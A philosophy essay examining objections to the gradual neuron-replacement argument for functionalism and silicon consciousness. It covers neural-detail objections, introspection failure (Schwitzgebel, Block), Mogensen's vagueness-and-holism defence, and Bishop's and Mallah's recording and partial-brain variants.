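Giovanni Santostasi, who took Resch's side in the 2023 exchange, argued that neurotransmitters only carry information. He said that whatever they do at a synapse, the result is a train of electrical spikes in the next neuron. Cao thinks there is much more to a brain than spikes. She, Block and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith have all questioned whether silicon could copy a neuron finely enough. They were responding to Chalmers and others who use similar thought experiments, not to Resch.

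One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes and affects many neurons. Seth explains that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas in more places than is feasible. He adds that some spikes help protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen, so even its signals are tied to its metabolism.

Block mentions gap junctions, channels that let many types of molecules flow directly from one neuron to another. He thinks it may be difficult or impossible to simulate such mechanisms in real time in a small space. Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes him on this in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. Despite this doubt, Block goes on to assume that the replacement would work. His main objection is that even a successful replacement wouldn't show that experience had stayed the same.

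Godfrey-Smith doubts that a perfect functional duplicate is possible. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the chip, the chip is doing something slightly different. He argues that these differences would add up as more neurons were replaced, changing the person's experience "First a little, then a lot", and would also show in their behaviour.

At the talk, Chalmers raised a reply from *The Conscious Mind*. Brains are noisy, so a neuron's output in given circumstances varies within a range. A chip whose output falls within that range does as well as the neuron reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change through use and respond differently when the same stimulus returns. Comparing single operations therefore misses differences that grow over time.

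Chalmers has the better of this exchange, I think, if one compares the right things.

Noise accumulates in an ordinary brain too, so if the same brain started twice from the same state, its two histories would soon diverge. Replacing neurons with chips matters only if it gives the brain a history outside the range it could have had anyway, for example by altering how its cells change with use. Godfrey-Smith gives reasons to expect such a shift, but its size is an empirical question.

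A shift of that kind wouldn't refute functionalism either. Resch would predict that experience changes roughly as much as the brain's functioning does. His view is threatened only if experience can change greatly while the functioning stays almost the same.

Seth says the objections based on neural detail make silicon minds less plausible but don't rule them out. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, accept that an exact substitute for a neuron would probably have to be another biological neuron. They argue that human-like consciousness may therefore need something very like a human brain, but that beings made of other materials and organized differently could still be conscious in their own way.

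### Living tissue

In *Forget Zombies, Let's Talk Torture* (2012), Weinberg argued with Papaioannou, not Resch. He welcomed implants that repair or augment a brain, but he expected wholesale replacement to end in coma, psychosis or death. He compared it to rebuilding New York. Residents can get used to a few new buildings, but the more of the city is replaced, the less they can absorb the loss.

Papaioannou asked Weinberg to imagine well-tested implants for every part of the brain. Papaioannou then asked why someone would be fine with twelve of them but not with thirteen, and what physical law the thirteenth would break. Weinberg answered that it would break no law, but that it was a mistake to assume the implants were equivalent to living tissue. He pointed out that a slightly larger dose of LSD can make the difference between feeling normal and hallucinating for hours.

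Weinberg also suggested that the living parts of a brain compensate for the artificial ones. If so, an implant could pass every test in a healthy brain and still fail once too few neurons remained to compensate for it. This is a good reason to distrust tests of single implants. But an implant that relies on neurons to make up for its faults doesn't interact with its neighbours as a neuron would, so it isn't the kind of part Papaioannou meant. Weinberg's other reason, that implants have no experiences and so a collection of them has none either, assumes the point in dispute.

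### Practice and principle

The argument is about what the laws of nature allow, so it wouldn't be affected if engineers never managed to make a replacement neuron or to install one without damaging the brain. Chalmers considers the possibility that a silicon replacement wouldn't fit in the head, and thinks this doesn't affect the principle. But the argument does require that the laws of nature allow something other than a neuron to do a neuron's work. Cao's objection is serious because a limit on how much computing can be done in a small space in a millisecond might make this impossible in principle.

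Even if replacing neurons with silicon were impossible in principle, that would not refute organizational invariance, as Cao acknowledges. The impossibility would be a bigger problem for Resch's argument, because he wants to reach a conclusion about computers. He couldn't apply the fading and dancing qualia arguments directly to a computer if there were no possible series of part-silicon brains between it and a person.

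Resch could still argue indirectly. Chalmers argues that gradual replacement must be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. An ordinary brain and Smigrodzki's D-glutamate brain might be two such systems. If the principle is general, it also covers a computer that simulates an entire brain with the right causal organization, including nitric oxide. That computer could be as large and slow as necessary, since it wouldn't have to keep up with living neurons. Resch would again have to assume that speed makes no difference to experience.

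### Whether functions are real

In February 2025, Swobe, posting as gts, raised a different objection with Resch that would apply even if every replacement worked. A hiker who finds a sharp stone can use it as a knife, but the hiker assigns it that function. Swobe thinks all functions are like this. He argued that if functions exist only in the minds of observers, they can't explain what a mind is.

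Resch replied that Swobe was confusing two senses of "function". A knife's function is its purpose, but functionalists mean a process, such as nuclear fusion in the sun, which takes place whether or not anyone describes it. He added that a mind is a pattern that recognizes itself and so needs no outside interpreter. Terren Suydam, a new member of the group, argued that even function in the everyday sense doesn't depend on an observer, because a hummingbird with too short a beak starves whatever anyone thinks beaks are for. Swobe answered that people value the bird's life and therefore assign the beak the function of supporting it.

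The neuron replacement argument requires only that a chip respond to each signal as the neuron would have, so it doesn't depend on purposes. An observer can't make a faulty chip work by describing it differently. Swobe had anticipated this reply and claimed, citing David Hume, that minds assign causal structures too. But then observers would also assign glutamate's effect on its receptor, and Swobe's objection would apply equally to the chemical theories of consciousness he considers immune to it.

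His objection is stronger against computation, because which voltage counts as a 1 is partly a matter of convention. Chalmers' thought experiments avoid the problem by relying on causal organization. As a computationalist, Resch has to say which physical processes count as running a program, and his best available answer is Chalmers' requirement that the machine's states really depend on one another.

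Resch also told Swobe that neural networks can in principle compute anything computable, so whatever they are built on, such as their chemistry, is irrelevant to consciousness. That doesn't follow, because two machines that can each run any program may be running different ones, and changing a brain's chemistry could change what its networks do.

Later in the same thread, Resch said he wasn't sure whether simulating a brain's spikes would be enough or whether the molecules would have to be simulated. Either way, engineers would have to reproduce nitric oxide's influence on when neurons fire. They would have to reproduce everything else it does inside the cells only if the molecules matter.

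## Could experience fade or change without the person noticing?

If the engineering objections fail and the chips do whatever the neurons did, the person will behave exactly as before. Chalmers' argument then depends on the premise that a rational, attentive person could not lose most of their experience without noticing. Resch relies on the same premise against Allsop. Schwitzgebel, Block, Mogensen and Jacques Mallah have each found ways around it, though they were answering Chalmers or replacement arguments in general, not Resch.

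### One patient at five stages

In a thought experiment, a patient named Ruth looks at a ripe tomato while surgeons replace her neurons with chips in random order. They pause after each quarter of the work and ask her how the tomato looks. The table compares her answers with what she would experience under functionalism and under two theories on which chips cannot support experience. For sudden loss, experience is assumed to end when 60 per cent of her neurons have been replaced.

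| Neurons replaced | What Ruth says | Functionalism | Gradual loss | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | "Bright red" | Bright red | Bright red | Bright red |
| 25% | "Bright red" | Bright red | Duller red | Bright red |
| 50% | "Bright red" | Bright red | Washed-out pink | Bright red |
| 75% | "Bright red" | Bright red | A trace of colour | Nothing |
| 100% | "Bright red" | Bright red | Nothing | Nothing |

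If Ruth's experience fades gradually, she is conscious but wrong about her experience at the three middle stages. If it stops suddenly, she is never wrong while conscious, because her answer becomes false only when she has no experience. But replacing a single neuron would then take her from experiencing bright red to experiencing nothing.

Mogensen discusses an attempt by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez to make such a break less mysterious. They imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to the equation

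*dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵*

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. While *L* is above −1/4, vividness can settle at a level of about 0.7 or more. Just below −1/4, the only level at which it can settle is zero, so losing one more neuron could end the experience. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. He also points out that *H* still falls continuously, so the tomato would look pale to Ruth, however briefly, while she called it bright red.

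### Why asking her doesn't help

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" for whether a material can support consciousness. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, she asks people to imagine that a microchip is about to replace a part of their brain that underlies conscious experience. The replacement proceeds piece by piece, and the person checks along the way for any missing experience.

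Schwitzgebel and David Udell objected that this test cannot persuade the people who need it. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, applied the same objection to Chalmers's argument. Someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious won't believe Ruth at 100 per cent when she says that she sees bright red, because she would say so whether or not she saw anything. Ruth at 75 per cent gives the same answer, and much of the processing behind it already runs on chips, so the doubter has no obvious reason to believe her either.

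In a longer post with the same title (2024), Schwitzgebel described the problem as symmetrical. One could trust Ruth at 0 per cent and extend that trust along the series, or doubt her at 100 per cent and extend that doubt backwards. The thought experiment does not determine where either should stop.

He also explained how the error could arise, using a deliberately crude model in which one region of the brain detects what a person is experiencing by querying the others. If chips have replaced the visual cortex, they return the same signal the neurons would have, so the querying region still produces the judgment that Ruth is seeing red. Real introspection is surely messier, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced parts would have the same weakness.

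The view that introspection cannot be mistaken doesn't rescue the argument. Some philosophers hold this view because they think a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. But the doubter can then ask whether Ruth at 75 per cent is introspecting at all, or only producing the words that introspection would have produced.

In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), and again in an October 2025 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel wrote that gradual replacement is exactly the sort of case in which introspection should fail. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), he says only that it "might be". The weaker wording is better because the identical signals show that Ruth would not detect an error, but they don't show that she is making one.

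### The price of massive error

A functionalist can reply that Chalmers didn't rely on Joe's testimony. He assumed his opponent's account of what Joe experiences and asked whether a rational person with an undamaged mind could be so wrong. Explaining how the error arises doesn't make it smaller. In a July 2025 post, Schwitzgebel himself allowed that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of vision, yet on the opponent's account Joe is wrong about his headache and about the red uniforms in front of him.

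Mogensen reports that Block disputes the claim that Joe has no pathology, because Block thinks the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers answers that Joe's processes work as well as his own, since he and Joe are functional isomorphs. Block objects that this answer begs the question, because it counts only functional differences as damage. Block could raise the same objection when Chalmers sets aside patients who deny their own blindness.

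Block also observes, in a remark Schwitzgebel quotes with approval, that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". The lack of precedent is as much a problem for Chalmers as for his critics, because the surgery has no precedent either. The people whose introspection we trust all have normally functioning brains made entirely of neurons, so their reliability doesn't show whether it depends on the functioning or the neurons.

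Doubters can therefore keep their view, but the argument shows what else they must accept. If Ruth would judge that she sees bright red whether or not she does, the same processes produce that judgment before the surgery too. People would be right about their own experience only because they happen to be made of neurons, a fact that makes no difference to what they judge. One can accept this, much as people trust their eyes although a perfect trick of the light would fool them. Schwitzgebel grants that treating every stage alike would be more elegant, but he says the doubter already suspects that nature is inelegant here.

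That is a modest reason to prefer Resch's view. His conclusion depends on finding such cases implausible, and Schwitzgebel and Block can reject that judgment.

### The switch

The objection also applies to dancing qualia. Schwitzgebel compares the switch to a device between an observer and a red tree that turns the tree's red light green. The observer's eyes work perfectly, yet the tree looks green. Similarly, if the backup circuit produced blue experience but sent the usual signals to the rest of the brain, the person would unsurprisingly keep reporting red.

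An opponent might say that introspection happens wherever the experience does, so the switch would have to replace the introspecting region itself. Schwitzgebel answers that the person would then have no concept or memory that could register the change. He compares this to failing to notice a slightly different shade of maroon after a blink. This comparison is weaker than the one with the tree, because people miss small differences in shade when their memory for colour is coarse, but they can still remember colours well enough to tell red from blue.

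Chalmers has changed his mind about which argument is better. Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers considered the fading qualia argument stronger than the dancing qualia argument. The pages Resch sent to Allsop in 2022 set out the dancing qualia argument.

### Neither fading nor sudden loss

Mogensen instead tries to show that, under two assumptions, someone can believe that consciousness requires neurons and still accept everything Chalmers says about introspection.

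The first is that consciousness has vague boundaries. Suppose an experience is a pattern of brain activity in the way that water is liquid H₂O, so that the same pattern in another material would be something else. There is presumably no exact proportion of a system that must consist of neurons for its activity to count as brain activity. Mogensen imagines admirers of Aristotle who replace a bronze statue of him with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping its shape. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, though there is never a bronze of anyone else.

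The second assumption is holism. Everything Ruth experiences at a given moment, including the tomato, the surgeons' voices and the ache in her back, is a single pattern of activity across her brain. Each part of the pattern is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Replacing neurons changes the material but not the form of the pattern, so the pattern never becomes the one that would make the tomato look pink.

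Together, these assumptions imply that Ruth definitely sees bright red at 0 per cent. Around the middle, it is neither true nor false that she has that experience, and it is definitely false that she has any other. At 100 per cent she definitely has none. If *Xᵢ* is the patient at stage *i* and *E* is her original experience, then the statement

"*Xᵢ* has *E*, and *Xᵢ₊₁* does not have *E*"

is not true for any particular *i*. No single neuron switches her experience off, and at no stage does she see pink and call it red. Nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about their experience. On theories that allow degrees of truth, the statement that Ruth sees bright red becomes a little less true with each chip, but the tomato never looks any paler.

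Holism matters if the surgeons begin with the neurons that encode vision. Without holism, one would expect Ruth to lose her sight completely while still hearing voices and feeling her back, yet insist that she sees a tomato, which would be the same mistake Joe makes. If holism is true, she cannot lose only her sight. Mogensen explains that this doesn't apply to people blinded by damage to the visual cortex, because the overall pattern in their brains contains no visual information, while the pattern in Ruth's brain still does.

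It follows that if the visual neurons are a small enough share of the brain, the whole pattern still counts as brain activity after chips replace them, and Ruth sees bright red as vividly as ever with a silicon visual cortex. This result is friendlier to functionalism than one might expect, because chips can carry part of an experience if enough of the rest is neural. Mogensen's defence therefore doesn't help Allsop, who thinks that each pixel of redness needs the right substance.

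Philosophers who hold that vague words have exact but undiscoverable boundaries would have to say that replacing one particular neuron ends Ruth's experience. Mogensen thinks they needn't be embarrassed by this. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the activity that carries Ruth's experience might degrade while the tomato it represents stays bright red, until it represents nothing. The analogy makes sudden loss easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that experience works this way.

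Both assumptions are controversial, as Mogensen acknowledges. Chalmers, like many others, finds it intuitive that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen replies that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so ruling out borderline cases comes close to ruling out biological theories from the start. Rejecting holism would be fairer, but Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats. Others reject it because they think, as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme does, that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity need not be available for a person to report, so this view again casts doubt on the premise that people notice what they experience.

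Mogensen's argument shows that someone who already thinks neurons are special can answer Chalmers without contradiction, but it gives no reason to think they are special. It also answers the dancing qualia argument when Chalmers uses it against absent qualia, because the switch never gives Ruth a definite experience that differs from her original one. But it doesn't help someone who believes that a silicon brain would see blue where a biological one sees red. Against that view, the dancing qualia argument is as strong as its premise that the person would notice the change.

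### Recordings and missing parts

Gradual replacement may also support a conclusion that Resch would reject. According to Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mark Bishop used the method in 2002 to argue against computationalism. Bishop's argument starts with an entirely artificial brain, which Resch would consider conscious, and replaces its components one at a time with parts that step through a fixed sequence of states whatever signals reach them. These are the states the original components would have gone through on a particular occasion, so the system does the same things on that occasion even when every component has been replaced and it is replaying a recording.

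If small replacements that don't change behaviour always preserve experience, the recording is as conscious as the brain was. Yet it isn't computing anything, because it would have done the same if the tomato had been a lime. Computationalists need a computing system to be one that would respond differently to different inputs, because otherwise, Bishop argued, they could not distinguish a working computer from a rock. Resch needs this too, since he made the same demand of Swobe's rocking cradle. So he has to say that experience disappears somewhere along Bishop's series without any outward sign, which he refuses to believe about neurons and chips.

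Mallah quotes Chalmers' answer that the recorded parts gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so the fading qualia argument, which requires the beliefs to stay the same, doesn't apply. Mallah considers this reasonable but incomplete, because one could leave the regions responsible for beliefs intact and replace only the visual system with recorded parts. Ruth would then still believe she was seeing bright red. Mallah adds that an opponent of functionalism could use the same answer and say that silicon chips also destroy beliefs while preserving behaviour.

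Mallah prefers to imagine removing parts of the brain without replacing them. The remaining neurons still receive, at their cut edges, exactly the signals the missing ones would have sent. Consciousness must shrink as the brain does, because eventually no brain is left, but the remaining part cannot detect the loss. In Mallah's example, someone is adding 23 and 45 in their head. A partial brain might process only "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_" and be satisfied it had done the whole sum. If the visual system were gone but the belief regions remained, the partial brain would believe it could see.

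Mallah argues that, for a computationalist, a recorded part amounts to a missing part, so consciousness also shrinks along Bishop's series. This answers Bishop but undermines Chalmers's fading qualia argument, because it means that a conscious system can lose its sight without noticing. Mallah doesn't mind, since he is a functionalist who never found zombies plausible and doesn't need the argument, but Resch does need it.

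One can reconstruct a better reply from Resch's exchange with Swobe and his 2025 draft, although he was discussing other questions there. He could say that unnoticed loss is absurd only if all of a person's causal relations are intact, including those they are not using at the moment. Ruth with a recorded visual system doesn't meet this condition. If someone swapped the tomato for a lime, she would still report a tomato, whereas Ruth with working chips would report the lime. The recording leaves her impaired, even if nobody has found out yet, and impaired people can be wrong about what they see.

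The reply also applies to Mallah's partial brain if the signals at its edges come from a recording. If they instead come from a device that responds to the remaining neurons as the missing ones would have, that device is Papaioannou's black box, and he would deny that anything is missing.

This makes Resch's position consistent, but the position depends heavily on things that never happen. As long as nobody brings a lime, the chips and the recorded parts send Ruth's remaining neurons identical signals, and she gives identical answers. But Resch must say that she sees red with the chips and not with the recorded parts. Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how mere sensitivity to other inputs could affect experience, though he thinks it is equally hard to see how any physical property could. People who think that chips lack experience also believe that two versions of Ruth could give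 the same answers and experience different things, but they attribute the difference to what the parts are made of, while Resch would attribute it to how the parts would have responded to other inputs.
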